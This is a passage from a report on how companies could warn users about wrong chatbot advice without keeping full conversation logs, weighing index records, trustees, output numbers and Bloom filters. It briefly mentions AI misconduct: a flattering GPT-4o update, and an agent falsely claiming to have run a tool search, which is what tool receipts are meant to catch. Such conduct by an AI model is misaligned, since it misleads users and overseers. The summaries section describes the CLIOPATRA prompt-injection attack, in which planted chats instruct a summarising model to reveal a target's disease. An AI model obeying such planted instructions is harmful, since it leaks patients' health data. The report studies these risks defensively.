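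The drug safety system might pick up some harm from chatbots by accident. In the UK, MHRA (2026) invites reports of suspected drug reactions and medical device incidents through its Yellow Card scheme. Someone who became ill after taking the two medicines on the assistant's advice could report it there.

But the system would probably miss the cause. If 2% of the 2,000 recipients became ill and one case in 20 led to a report, there would be two reports, from different doctors, of a reaction that the leaflets already mention. Analysts look for new links between drugs and harm, and two more reports of a known interaction would not count as one. Unless somebody mentioned the chatbot in the report's free text, nobody would connect the two cases.

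Reports about AI would therefore need to describe the wrong answer as well as the injury. In one way they would be much easier to assess than drug reports. It can take hundreds of reports and a formula to decide whether a tablet causes fainting, but a pharmacist can compare a screenshot with the leaflets and see in minutes that the answer is dangerous, before anyone has been hurt. A useful report would need the name of the service, the date and the answer, but not the patient's identity or medical history, so it could hold less personal data than a report of a drug reaction.

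It is harder to say who should receive reports of wrong AI advice. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only after harm has occurred, and only to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act, but an ordinary chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't breach it. Public databases of AI incidents accept reports, but the people who run them can't make a company respond or inspect its logs.

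EMA's safety committee can judge drug risks because its members know about drugs. No single body could do that for AI advice, which covers subjects as different as heart medicines and eviction law. It would make more sense to send each report to whoever already regulates its subject, such as the financial regulator for answers about mortgages. These regulators might not have the power to make an AI company warn its users, so they would need a way to pass confirmed errors to an authority that does.

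For now, most reports of wrong answers go to the chatbot company, through a complaint or a thumbs-down button. A drug maker that receives a report of a side effect must record it, keep it retrievable, send it to the authorities by a deadline and submit to inspections. Chatbot companies usually have no such duties when a user gives a thumbs-down to a dangerous answer about medicines.

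## Can a company keep a way to warn people without keeping their conversations?

A company can delete its conversations and still warn people if it keeps a short record of who got an answer, when, and on what subject. The less detail it keeps, the more people get a warning they don't need. If the pharmacy chain records only that a customer asked about medicines, it has to warn 60,000 people to reach the 2,000 who got the wrong answer. A company could also ask customers for an address to use only for warnings, give an outsider the key to the record, or write to everyone with an account. Companies and health authorities already use versions of some of these designs, but nobody appears to have built one for recalling a chatbot's advice.

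### Logs that leave out the text

Microsoft already offers something close to such a record. Its audit log for Copilot, the assistant in its office software, records who used Copilot and when, the model's name and version, and the files Copilot opened to write its answer. It lists each question and answer by number instead of quoting them. Administrators of Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, can't turn off activity collection, but they can set a policy against keeping the text of questions and answers.

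An employer could use this log to recall wrong advice. If Copilot had been quoting an out-of-date parental leave policy, the personnel department could email everyone whose answer drew on that file, without knowing exactly what Copilot told each person. The log is less good at protecting privacy, because it links each entry to a user and a file name can reveal the subject.

Companies mostly keep such records for their own engineers and security staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, systems that take actions such as changing a booking. Of these, 37 clearly showed how the system records what it does, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair a mistake, and only one clearly described a way for an affected person to challenge it. One researcher did the main coding of the documents, and companies may have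 safeguards they don't publish, so the counts describe the documents, not what companies do in practice. Still, they fit the earlier cases, in which the records helped the people fixing the software more than the people who had relied on it.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own limited view of one common record, with the same identifier on every view. They don't recommend keeping more information.

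The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) includes an example that is very close to an advice recall. A company's app gives medical advice based on the symptoms people report. With the users' consent, one division checks whether the advice matched medical guidelines, and it sees codes instead of names. If a patient needs to hear that the advice was wrong, the division passes the code and a message to another team, which looks up the patient and sends the message. The division can still read the data it is checking, but an index record would have to work after the conversation has been deleted.

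### What does a warning need from a chat log?

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* offers a useful test for any such record. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes asking whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each get the answers they are entitled to without seeing irrelevant personal information. For a recall, the question is who may have received the wrong answer. Here is an ordinary chat log checked against it, much as EMA checked the fields in its side-effect reports:

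| Field in the chat log | Does a warning need it? | What the index record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, phone number | Only at the moment of sending | Nothing (they stay in the customer's account) |
| Account number | Yes, as the link to the customer | A random session code |
| Exact time | No, the day is enough | The date |
| Model version | Yes | The version |
| Question | No, but its subject helps | A subject code |
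| Answer | Only to tell right answers from wrong ones | Nothing |
| Documents the assistant used | Yes, if one of them was faulty | A document number |
| IP address and device | No | Nothing |
| Thumbs up or down | No | Nothing |

Even the exact time could give a customer away, since a husband who remembers his wife typing on her phone at 11:42 one night could pick out her entry. Losing the answer would hurt a recall most, because without it the chain can't tell which customers got bad advice.

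The document number can also expose private information. If the assistant drew on the leaflet for a heart medicine, the leaflet's number reveals as much as the medicine's name. The chain could instead record the version of its whole leaflet collection. That would help it work out whom to warn after a faulty update, but not if one leaflet had always been wrong.

Identifying details also turn up in unexpected places. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how much AI agents' activity records disclose, considers an agent that returned the wrong customer's data. An engineer who deletes the customer details before sharing the activity record may remove the evidence of the mistake but leave an encoded identifier in a notification. The index should therefore hold only values from fixed lists, not free text.

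### How an index record would work

The index record is a proposal, but the pharmacy chain and its software supplier already have most of the parts, including the session codes and the table that matches them to customers.

When a conversation ends, the supplier's software picks a subject from a fixed list and writes the entry. Anthropic already sorts conversations by subject with Clio, a tool that uses language models to summarise how people use Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 invented chats, and it recovered their broad categories with 94% accuracy. At that rate, the software would file about 120 of the 2,000 wrong answers under the wrong subject, and the chain would never warn those customers. A full Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so cost is no obstacle.

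The supplier can skip subjects on which a wrong answer does little damage. If it writes entries only for conversations about medicines, 940,000 of the million conversations produce no entry. It can also skip visitors who didn't sign in, because the chain has no address for them. With 60% of customers signed in, that leaves 36,000 entries.

The supplier stores the entries and the chain stores the table. Each firm could keep its half for 120 days, if the chain's slowest error took that long to surface, while still deleting the conversations after 30. Each conversation should have its own code, because with one lasting code per customer, anyone who obtained the index could link four months of a customer's questions. *Where the Evidence Lives* reports a similar effect on a smaller scale in one workflow, where an agent's records were easier to link when codes stayed the same throughout a run.

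On day 90, when the chain finds the error, staff search the index for sessions tagged "medicines" from the 90 days that used the affected model versions. The search returns a list of session codes without names. A pharmacist confirms that the answer was dangerous, a privacy officer approves the list, and a third colleague opens the table and sends the warning. The chain should log every opening of the table in a form that nobody can edit unnoticed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes tamper-evident logs for AI systems generally, and here the chain could use one to catch an employee who looked up an ex-partner.

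After 120 days, the chain deletes its rows and the supplier deletes its entries. If a customer asks for deletion sooner, the chain deletes her row at once and asks the supplier to delete the entry. When the chain finds an error, it only needs to pause deletion for the matching entries.

A thief who broke into the supplier's systems would get dates and subjects but no names. If he also broke into the chain's systems, he would learn that a named customer asked about medicines on 4 March, but not that she had a hip replacement or that her husband has Parkinson's. An employee with access to both systems could learn the same, so nobody should have both. A court could order both firms to hand over their records, but those would not include the conversations.

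### How much detail should the index hold?

Suppose that 60,000 of the million conversations carry the code "medicines". Of these, 5,000 are about whether the two dangerous medicines can be taken together, and in 2,000 of those the customer got the wrong answer. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each conversation belongs to a different customer and that the chain can reach them all.

If the chain warns everyone under "medicines", 2,000 of the 60,000 warnings, or about 3%, go to the right people. If the index names the two medicines, the chain warns 5,000 people and 40% of the warnings go to the right people, but each entry shows which drugs a customer was asking about. Two drug names can be enough to identify an illness.

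As a middle option, the chain could sort all pairs of medicines at random into ten groups and record only the group for each conversation. If the other 55,000 conversations spread evenly, the group with the dangerous pair would contain 5,500 of them plus the 5,000 about that pair, or 10,500 in all.

| What the index shows | People to warn | Warnings that are right | Chance that an entry in the pool concerns the two medicines |
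|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the customer used the assistant | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| "Medicines" | 60,000 | 3% | 8% |
| One of ten random groups of pairs | 10,500 | 19% | 48% |
| The two medicines by name | 5,000 | 40% | 100% |

The random groups protect customers less than they seem to. A thief who had the list of groups could guess that any customer in that group had asked about the two medicines and be right almost half the time.

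This isn't bad luck with the numbers. Of the people who asked about the pair, 40% got the wrong answer, so:

**share of right warnings = 40% × share of the pool that asked about the pair**

The last factor also measures how sure a thief can be about what a customer asked. If a company uses finer subject codes to make its warnings more accurate, a stolen index becomes more revealing in the same proportion.

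Dates and model versions are an exception because they can shrink the pool without revealing anything about anyone's health. If a faulty update had been live for only nine of the 90 days, filtering by date would cut the pool from 60,000 to about 6,000. In the pharmacy example, the fault lasted all 90 days, so the date doesn't help.

The chain can also combine the index with the conversations it still has. For the last 30 days, staff can read the text and write to the 342 affected customers they can identify and reach. For the 60 days before that, they can use the index, which lists 40,000 conversations under "medicines". Of these, 24,000 came from signed-in customers, and 21,600 of those have working contact details. If the software filed every conversation correctly, writing to all 21,600 would reach another 720 people who got the wrong answer. That would bring the total to 1,062, about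 three times as many as the chain could reach without the index. It would also worry roughly 20,900 people who had received no wrong answer.

### Can summaries replace the index?

Companies now have tools that show what people ask a chatbot without anyone reading the chats, and a company might want to use one to run a recall. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, writes a short description of each conversation's topic, groups similar conversations, drops groups that are too small, and has a model summarize each remaining group. Another model then removes groups whose summaries contain private information. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says employees get no access to raw conversations in these analyses.

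Such a summary could help the chain decide how widely to advertise a warning. It can't produce a mailing list, because the grouping deliberately removes the link to individuals. It is also poor at revealing unusual errors, since Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns.

Anthropic does keep the link to accounts when it uses Clio to catch people who break its rules. For this purpose, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A recall would also need to get from a topic to a group of accounts, and nothing in the design would stop a company from using a similar system to find users its model had misled. But the system works only on conversations that still exist, so it would make a search faster without extending it to deleted conversations.

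Summaries can reveal private details even when they name nobody. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using invented medical chats mixed with real ones on other subjects. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. He submits copies of a chat that mentions those details, one fewer than the minimum group size. If the target's chat lands in the same group, the group becomes just large enough to be kept. Hidden instructions in the planted chats then tell the summarising model to include the target's disease. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, almost always correctly. It succeeded less often when the system analysed more chats.

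The attack matters more now that Anthropic publishes some of these summaries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that in spring 2026 the company let three outside research institutions run studies with the tool and commissioned an extra privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations. Planting enough conversations in Claude's real traffic would be difficult, since an attacker might need millions. For the pharmacy chain, the attack is a good reason to record a code from a fixed list, because an attacker can't insert a sentence about someone's illness into a code that only ever means "medicines".

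Researchers have also built summaries with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. Roughly, the guarantee limits how much any one conversation can change the result:

**P(result with her conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ**

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how strict the guarantee is. With ε = 1, her conversation can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. *Urania* (2025) applied this to chatbot conversations by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. Its guarantee covers a single conversation, so a user with many conversations can influence the result more, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes. *SHIP* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a newer system that produces structured summaries.

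No list of people to warn can meet this guarantee, because whether a customer's name belongs on the list depends entirely on whether she had the conversation. A company that wants to send direct notices has to keep something that identifies people, but it can choose how little to keep and who can read it.

### An address for warnings only

EU product law already requires companies with registration schemes to let customers give separate contact details for recalls. The chain could do the same in the chat, though no chatbot company seems to do it yet. After an answer about medicines, the assistant would ask whether the customer wants to leave an email address or phone number, and promise to use it only if the answer turns out to be wrong.

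This is the only one of the four designs that helps people without an account. In the pharmacy example, 800 of the 2,000 recipients never signed in. American parents registered car seats at a rate of 27% once they had a prepaid card. If the same share of these 800 people left an address, and 90% of the addresses worked, the chain could reach about 194 more people. People may be more willing to type an address than to post a card, or they may be more reluctant because the subject is their health.

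Asking at this point would also get the chain explicit consent, the cleanest of its legal grounds for holding health data.

An email address is riskier to store than a session code. If the chain keeps it next to the subject, a thief gets a list of email addresses of people who asked about medicines, many of which include a surname. The chain should therefore treat the address like any other contact detail and store it separately from the index, under a code. A court could order the chain to produce the addresses, and the marketing department might want to use them as a list of people with health problems. The customer can protect herself by giving a forwarding address that she can switch off later.

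Customers also mistype addresses, and a warning about heart medicine could then reach a stranger. The chain can catch most typing errors by immediately sending a confirmation that doesn't mention the subject.

### A key held by someone else

Germany uses an outside keyholder for its national register of medical implants, according to the health ministry's patient leaflet, *Implant Register* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2024). Hospitals have to report every breast implant operation, and the requirement will later cover knees, hips and heart valves. A trust centre at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, receives the patient's health insurance number and replaces it with a random code. A separate office at the ministry stores the medical details under that code. If reports show that an implant is dangerous, patients can hear about it right away.

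Neither office has the patient's name or address, so someone else must use the insurance number to write to the patient. Patients can't object to the register, and the law sets no date for deleting their data, although the register must anonymise it once nobody needs the individual records. Those terms may suit an implant that stays in someone's body for 20 years, but they would be far too burdensome for a question about tablets.

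The chain could have a trustee, such as a pharmacists' professional body, hold the table linking session codes to customers. The contract might let the trustee open the table only after an independent pharmacist has confirmed a risk of serious injury and the chain has specified the dates and subject. It might also require the trustee to send the warning itself, so the chain never learns who received it. No employee of the chain could then look up a customer without the trustee's help.

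A rule limiting warnings to cases of serious injury would exclude a wrong answer about a mortgage that could cause someone to lose her house. If the trustee took three weeks to decide, the warning could be useless. A trustee serving hundreds of companies would be an attractive target because its tables would show which pharmacies, banks and clinics each person had consulted.

Splitting the key this way probably wouldn't exempt the chain's index from privacy law, since the chain could still ask its trustee to contact particular customers. A court could also order the trustee to open the table, though the judge would have to decide that openly, and the trustee could argue against it.

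There is a variation that gets around much of the trade-off between accurate warnings and a revealing index. It uses public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. This is also a proposal:

1. The trustee creates the two keys, gives the supplier the locking key and keeps the unlocking key.
2. For each conversation, the index shows "medicines" in plain text and holds the names of the medicines in locked form. The supplier discards the names after locking them.
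3. When the chain finds the error, it sends the trustee the 60,000 locked fields with their session codes, but no customer names.
4. The trustee unlocks them and returns only the 5,000 codes that match the two medicines.
5. The chain looks up those 5,000 customers in its own table and warns them.

40% of the chain's warnings are right, and a thief who stole both halves of the record would learn only that a customer asked about medicines. Between recalls, the trustee holds a key and no customer data, so a thief could steal much less from it. If the trustee lost the key, the chain would have to warn all 60,000. To prevent that, cryptographers can split the key among three holders so that any two can rebuild it, but a single holder learns nothing from their share.

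Once the recall begins, the chain still learns which 5,000 customers asked about the pair, unless the trustee sends the messages too. A dishonest manager could also invent an error to find out who takes a certain drug, so the independent pharmacist matters as much as the encryption.

### A message to every account

The simplest design needs no new record. The chain writes to everyone who had an active account during the 90 days, as DoNotPay did when it emailed its past subscribers. An attacker, a court or an insider could learn only who used the assistant, which the chain's account system already shows. Customers without an account get no warning.

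If 600,000 customers were signed in and the contact details worked for 90% of them, the chain would send 540,000 messages to reach 1,080 people who got the wrong answer. For each of those people, 499 others would get a needless warning, compared with 29 under the "medicines" code and 1.5 if the chain could identify the pair.

Those ratios determine when a broad warning is worth sending. If a useful warning does a recipient *B* units of good and a needless one does *H* units of harm, *B* must be more than 499 times *H*. That could easily be true when the harm is ten seconds of reading and the benefit is avoiding a bleed, but not if even a few readers in a thousand get scared and stop taking a medicine they need. Repeated warnings increase *H*, because a customer who gets a needless one every month will soon ignore them all, including the one meant for her.

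An account-wide message works best when the fault affected most answers, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. If an error affected one conversation in 500, the chain could use the message to invite customers to check their own answers, provided they have some private way to look them up.

### When the warning itself does harm

A warning can expose the person it is meant to protect. A text that reads "You asked us about combining these two medicines" may appear on a phone that a whole family uses. A partner may read the email first, or a parent may open the letter because their teenage daughter used the family loyalty card. If the medicine is a contraceptive or an HIV drug, the discovery could harm the person more than the drug interaction would.

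A vague warning such as "We have a safety notice about an answer from our assistant. Please sign in to read it" looks like a scam, and people have learned to delete those. Criminals could also copy it, especially after a recall has been in the news. The chain could instead leave out links and ask customers to speak to any pharmacist or open the app themselves.

Even a vaguely worded message can reveal something just by arriving. If newspapers have reported that the chain is writing to people who asked about two heart medicines, anyone who sees the envelope can guess what the letter is about. A message to every account reveals much less, because it shows only that the recipient has an account. Even that can be too much if the service deals only with addiction or abortion.

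The designs also differ in how much choice they give the customer. An index record points to the contact details in her account, which may be ten years old and shared with an ex-husband. If she leaves an address for warnings only, she can pick a channel that nobody else reads. The chain could offer account holders the same choice by adding a setting such as "app only, no letters or calls".

A pharmacist who calls a landline should ask for the customer by name and say nothing about medicines to anyone else, even if she has to call several times. If the combination of medicines could kill the customer within days, she may have to judge that leaving a fuller message would do less harm, and the chain should decide in advance who may make that judgment.

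## Can people check their own past answers without being traced?

People could check their own past answers privately if their phone or computer kept a random number for each one. The company would assign the numbers and publish those of the wrong answers, and each customer's device would look for its own numbers on the list. The company wouldn't learn who found a match. Phones and browsers already make similar checks for exposure to infections, leaked passwords and unsafe websites, but nobody appears to have built one for a chatbot's advice. It would work only if someone identified the wrong answers and customers still had their numbers.

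### A number on every answer

An output number is a random number attached to one answer, and it works like the batch number on a medicine packet. In the pharmacy example, a recall could go like this:

1. The assistant answers a question and sends the customer's phone a 16-byte random number with the answer. The app saves the number.
2. The software company stores the number with the answer, the date and the model version. It does not store the question, the account or the session code.
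3. On day 90 the chain finds the error. A pharmacist picks out the 2,000 wrong answers, and the chain publishes their numbers in a signed list, together with the warning.
4. Every copy of the app downloads the whole list once a day and compares it with the numbers saved on the phone.
5. If a number matches, the app shows the warning.

A 16-byte number has so many possible values that nobody could guess one, and two answers would practically never share one. The 2,000 numbers take up 32 kilobytes, less than most photos, so every phone can download the whole list, including phones whose owners never asked about medicines. If a phone sent the chain only its own numbers to check, it would reveal which answers its owner had received.

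Customers who use a web page need a code they can write down or print. Eight characters from an alphabet of 32 allow about 1.1 trillion codes, which is plenty for a million answers. A customer who miscopied her code would probably find no match and be falsely reassured, so the code needs an extra check character, like the check digits in a bank account number. The web page should also download the full list and compare the codes inside her browser.

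### What the company still has to know

The company can't delete everything under this design, because somebody has to decide which 2,000 numbers go on the list. The simplest way to do that is to keep a record of the outputs without recording who received them.

Such a record can still be traced to someone. Like the index record, it should include the date but not the time, because anyone with the login records could match an exact time to a customer. Removing identifying details from the answers is harder, because an assistant may repeat what a customer told it, such as "Since you are recovering from a hip replacement…". The chain should treat the record as personal data and delete it once there has been time to find errors from that period.

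The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up, sets rules for records of this kind. It helps companies follow the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, and it lets them log outputs so that they can later check whether a text came from their system. A company that does this must log only outputs, set a limited retention period and delete the entries once they have served their purpose. It must also let deployers control what it logs and for how long.

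A recall is a different purpose from checking where a text came from, so the chain would have to state it separately. The log is also optional. An earlier draft required it "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, but signing doesn't mean they log anything.

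If the chain doesn't want to store the answers, it could keep only the number, date and broad subject of each conversation, like a company-held index record without a link to an account. It would then have to list all 60,000 conversations about medicines. The list would still be a manageable 960 kilobytes, but most of the matches would be unnecessary unless the phone could narrow them down.

### Making a long list small

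A list of 10 million numbers would take up 160 megabytes, too much to send to every phone each day. A Bloom filter is a compressed list that takes far less space but sometimes gives a false match.

The company stores the list of recalled numbers in a long row of digits, which all start as zeros. For each recalled number, seven fixed formulas each give a position in the row, and the company changes those positions to ones. To check a saved number, the phone applies the same formulas and looks at the seven positions they give. If any is still zero, the number is definitely not on the list. If all seven are ones, it probably is, though other numbers may have set them by coincidence.

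With 10 bits for each recalled number, about half the row ends up as ones, so the chance that all seven positions are ones by coincidence is about (1/2)^7, or 0.8%. Doubling the space to 20 bits per number allows 14 formulas instead of seven and cuts the chance to (1/2)^14, or about 0.006%.

| Recalled answers | Plain list | Filter, 10 bits each | Filter, 20 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 kB | 2.5 kB | 5 kB |
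| 60,000 | 960 kB | 75 kB | 150 kB |
| 10 million | 160 MB | 12.5 MB | 25 MB |
| False matches per harmless answer | Practically none | 0.8% | 0.006% |

A false-match rate of 0.8% applies to each saved answer, so someone with 300 harmless answers on her phone would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 bits per entry, the chance falls to about 2%, so the larger filter is well worth the extra space.

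Firefox does better than this with website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Issuers sometimes revoke a certificate, for example because someone has stolen its key. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes how Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stored the status of more than 900 million valid and 8 million revoked certificates in 6.7 megabytes. That is under seven bits for each revoked certificate, with no false matches among the certificates the list covers.

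A second filter corrects the first. Mozilla can build it because it has a list of all the certificates in question, so it can work out in advance which good ones the first filter would wrongly flag. A company with a record of every output number could do the same. Schanck also saves space by grouping certificates, because some issuers revoke far more than others. Wrong answers probably cluster too, for instance in the days after a bad update.

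Schanck reports that an earlier version of CRLite needed about 26 megabytes of downloads every 10 days, one reason Mozilla never switched it on for everyone. The new version averages 300 kilobytes a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, and desktop Firefox has used it by default since version 137. Old entries drop off the list because certificates expire within 398 days, but advice has no expiry date, so the company would have to decide when to stop listing a number.

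### Asking a server without giving much away

Before Firefox used lists of revoked certificates, it checked a site's certificate with the issuer when the user went to the site. The issuer could see which site the user was about to visit, and anyone watching the connection often could too. A "check your answer" page that sends the customer's number to the pharmacy chain would have the same flaw.

A website can check whether a password has leaked without revealing it to the service that holds the list. Have I Been Pwned, a database of passwords from data breaches, stores each password as a 40-character hash. Hunt, in *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, explains that a website sends only the first five characters of the hash. In his example, the service returns 788 possible endings, and the website checks whether its own is among them. The service learns only that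 the password is one of many whose hashes start with those five characters.

Even five characters can reveal a lot about a password. Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, simulated an attacker who knows someone's username and has seen the five characters. For people whose accounts had not appeared in a leak, the attacker could guess 71% of passwords within 1,000 tries, 12 times as many as without the characters. The characters help this much because people choose predictable passwords.

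Output numbers are random, which removes that problem, but the company knows every number it has issued. Five characters divide the numbers into about a million groups, and the pharmacy chain has a million answers, so a typical group would contain about one answer. Sending five characters would reveal almost as much as sending the whole number.

The method suits a much bigger service, but for most people, downloading the smaller Bloom filter is still simpler and more private. Suppose a company has given a billion answers and recalled 10 million. If a phone sends three characters, its answer is hidden among about 244,000 others, and the reply is 39 kilobytes. But a phone checking 300 answers would download almost 12 megabytes, about the size of the filter, and would reveal 300 fragments from a single internet address.

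Private set intersection lets two parties find out which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's Password Checkup uses it. The browser scrambles the username and password and sends them with a short piece of a hash. The server scrambles them again with its own secret key and returns them with a group of leaked entries scrambled with the same key. The browser then removes its own scrambling and looks for a match. The server never sees the password, and the browser can't read the entries that don't match.

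Li and colleagues found the method too demanding to run against billions of entries at once, so Google first narrows the search to a group of entries. The method also adds little to a recall, because strangers learn nothing from a published list of random numbers. It would be useful if the list contained guessable information, such as names or email addresses.

Google's test also measured whether people acted on the warnings. Only 26% of the warnings led to a new password, even though the roughly 670,000 users had chosen to install a security tool and saw the warnings as they were logging in.

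### Searching the history on the phone

If the company has no record of its answers, users' phones can look for the wrong ones. The chain publishes a description of the error that includes the dates, the names of the two medicines with their brand names and common misspellings, and perhaps a small program that recognises answers calling the combination safe. Each phone searches its owner's saved conversations and shows any likely match beside the correction.

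Affected answers would be as hard for the search to recognise as for the chain's own staff, but mistakes would do less harm because a customer can settle a doubtful match by reading her own answer, without anyone else seeing it. The chain can therefore use a looser search that catches more of the wrong answers. The search can also reach back to day 10, long after the chain has deleted its own copy of the conversation.

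The phone then has to hold the whole conversation. Anyone who can unlock it could read about the customer's illness, whereas they could learn nothing from an output number alone until a recall. The software could also search for other things. A government might order the company to look for conversations about abortion and report what it found. The app should be unable to report a match, and the company should publish every search so outsiders can inspect it.

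This method suits services that delete conversations from their own servers early, such as the pharmacy chain's. ChatGPT and similar services keep ordinary chat histories on their servers, so they could run the same search without using the phone.

### What the COVID-19 apps achieved

During the Covid-19 pandemic, millions of phones privately checked whether they had been near the phone of someone who tested positive. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) describes the system, which Google developed with Apple. Each phone created a random 16-byte key every day and used it to produce identifiers that it broadcast over Bluetooth. Nearby phones saved the identifiers they received. A user who tested positive could upload her keys from the previous 14 days. Other phones regularly downloaded the new keys, worked out which identifiers they would have produced, and compared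 them with the ones they had saved. Because the phones did the matching, the server never learned whom she had met.

The NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales used this system. In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimate that its contact tracing prevented about 1 million infections (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The app sent about 7 million notifications. Recently notified users usually had at least three times the odds of testing positive that other users had, so the warnings mostly went to people at higher risk.

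Evaluations elsewhere also found benefits, on a smaller scale. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* estimates that the system prevented 64,000 cases in a year, with about 1.1 million notifications. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the app prevented at most 10,894 infections between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

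All these figures come from models. Nobody could follow individual users to see whether they stayed at home, and Kendall and colleagues say the anonymised, minimal data limited their analysis. A private recall would have the same drawback, because the chain wouldn't even know how many customers had seen the warning.

Low take-up was the other limit. In England and Wales, at most 29% of people aged 16 or over had contact tracing switched on, and only 40% to 55% of users who tested positive agreed to warn their contacts. Contact tracing also works only when both people in a meeting have the app, so if 29% of adults use it and they mix at random, it covers about 8% of meetings. A recall needs only the recipient's phone. If 29% of the pharmacy's 2,000 recipients still had their numbers on day 90, 580 people would get the warning, compared with the 342 the chain could contact from its 30-day logs.

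Even during a pandemic and with a national campaign, take-up of the COVID-19 app in England and Wales reached only 29%, and few people would install a separate app in case a chatbot had been wrong. Take-up rose after many venues had to collect visitors' details, because the app offered a quick way to check in. A chat app has a similar advantage because it can save output numbers for people already using it. Use of the COVID-19 app fell from the summer of 2021, possibly because of a wave of notifications that newspapers called the "pingdemic". Frequent recalls of minor errors could have the same effect.

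### Receipts for AI answers

Some AI companies already attach signatures to parts of a model's output, though not for recalls. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the "thinking" text that Claude produces before an answer, and Google does something similar with Gemini. When a developer sends the text back in a later request, the company can check that its own model wrote it. Outsiders can't use the signatures to prove where the text came from.

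*AEX* (2026) would attach a signed statement to each response as a receipt, tying the response to the request that produced it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes certificates from secure computers, which show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. These certificates confirm only where an answer came from, so they would be just as valid for a dangerous answer as for a good one. A recall list could then identify which certified answers were wrong.

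The receipt in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) is the closest in form to an output number. It contains a unique identifier, a time, hashes of the input and output, and a signature. Software stores a receipt locally whenever an AI agent uses a tool such as an email search, so that it can catch the agent claiming to have run a search it never ran. Only someone with the secret key can check the signature, so a customer with a receipt would still need the company's help to prove anything.

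*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chat histories that outsiders can verify. The researchers point out that screenshots are easy to forge, and that a conversation may have several versions because people edit their questions, ask for new answers and delete old ones. In their system, the user and the server both sign a code that covers the whole account. A Python prototype added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

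For a recall, each regenerated answer needs its own number. If a customer asked three times and only the second answer was wrong, the recall list should name the second. When a user deletes a conversation, Xing and colleagues' system leaves a code behind as evidence of what existed before. A recall system doesn't need that code, and many users would rather not have it.

Companies may be reluctant to issue signed receipts that customers can check for themselves, because customers could use them as evidence against the company. Jake Moffatt needed a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him, and a signed receipt would have been far harder to dispute. A company can avoid this risk by issuing plain output numbers, which allow recalls but carry no signature.

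### Fake lists and missing lists

A false recall could do serious harm, for example by telling thousands of people to stop taking a heart medicine. The chain should sign each list with a secret key, and the app should ignore any list whose signature doesn't match. Because someone could steal the key, the chain could also require a second signature from an outside body, such as a pharmacists' association. Signatures don't stop fake recall emails, which is another reason to show warnings inside the app.

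An attacker might instead block the list. The chain should publish a new signed and dated list every day even when it has nothing to add, and the app should tell the customer if it hasn't received one for a week.

The company could also abuse the system by sending one customer a special list containing a single number, then watching whether she calls the pharmacy. This is much easier to catch if the company publishes one list for everyone, in a place where outsiders can compare copies. Xing and colleagues propose something similar for chat records, with a user's devices comparing signed copies to detect a server that shows them different versions. The app must also download every warning along with the list, because fetching a warning only after a match would reveal the match.

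A public list also shows how many answers the company got wrong. Journalists and regulators would find that useful, but it may make companies less willing to publish one.

### Deleted chats and copied text

The phone can only check the conversation numbers it still has. A customer who deletes a conversation would normally expect its number to be deleted too, though the app could offer to keep just the number. In a temporary chat, saving the number without asking would break the promise that the chat leaves no history, particularly on a shared computer. The assistant could show the number on screen and let the customer decide whether to write it down. Numbers are also lost when someone changes phones without moving her data.

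If the customer pastes the answer into a message to her father, the number isn't copied with it, because ordinary text has no hidden field to store it. The EU's code allows for this and instead calls for companies to put an invisible watermark in text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The watermark is meant to show that an AI system produced the text, and it need not identify the individual answer. This duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market in August.

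An answer that the customer downloads as a document is easier to check, because the file can carry signed data about its origin. The code encourages companies to include the time in this data and lets them add the model version. A company could also add the output number, so her father could check the file himself. For pasted text, the chain could offer a page that searches the text for the error within the reader's browser.

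### Does privacy law cover the customer's own copy?

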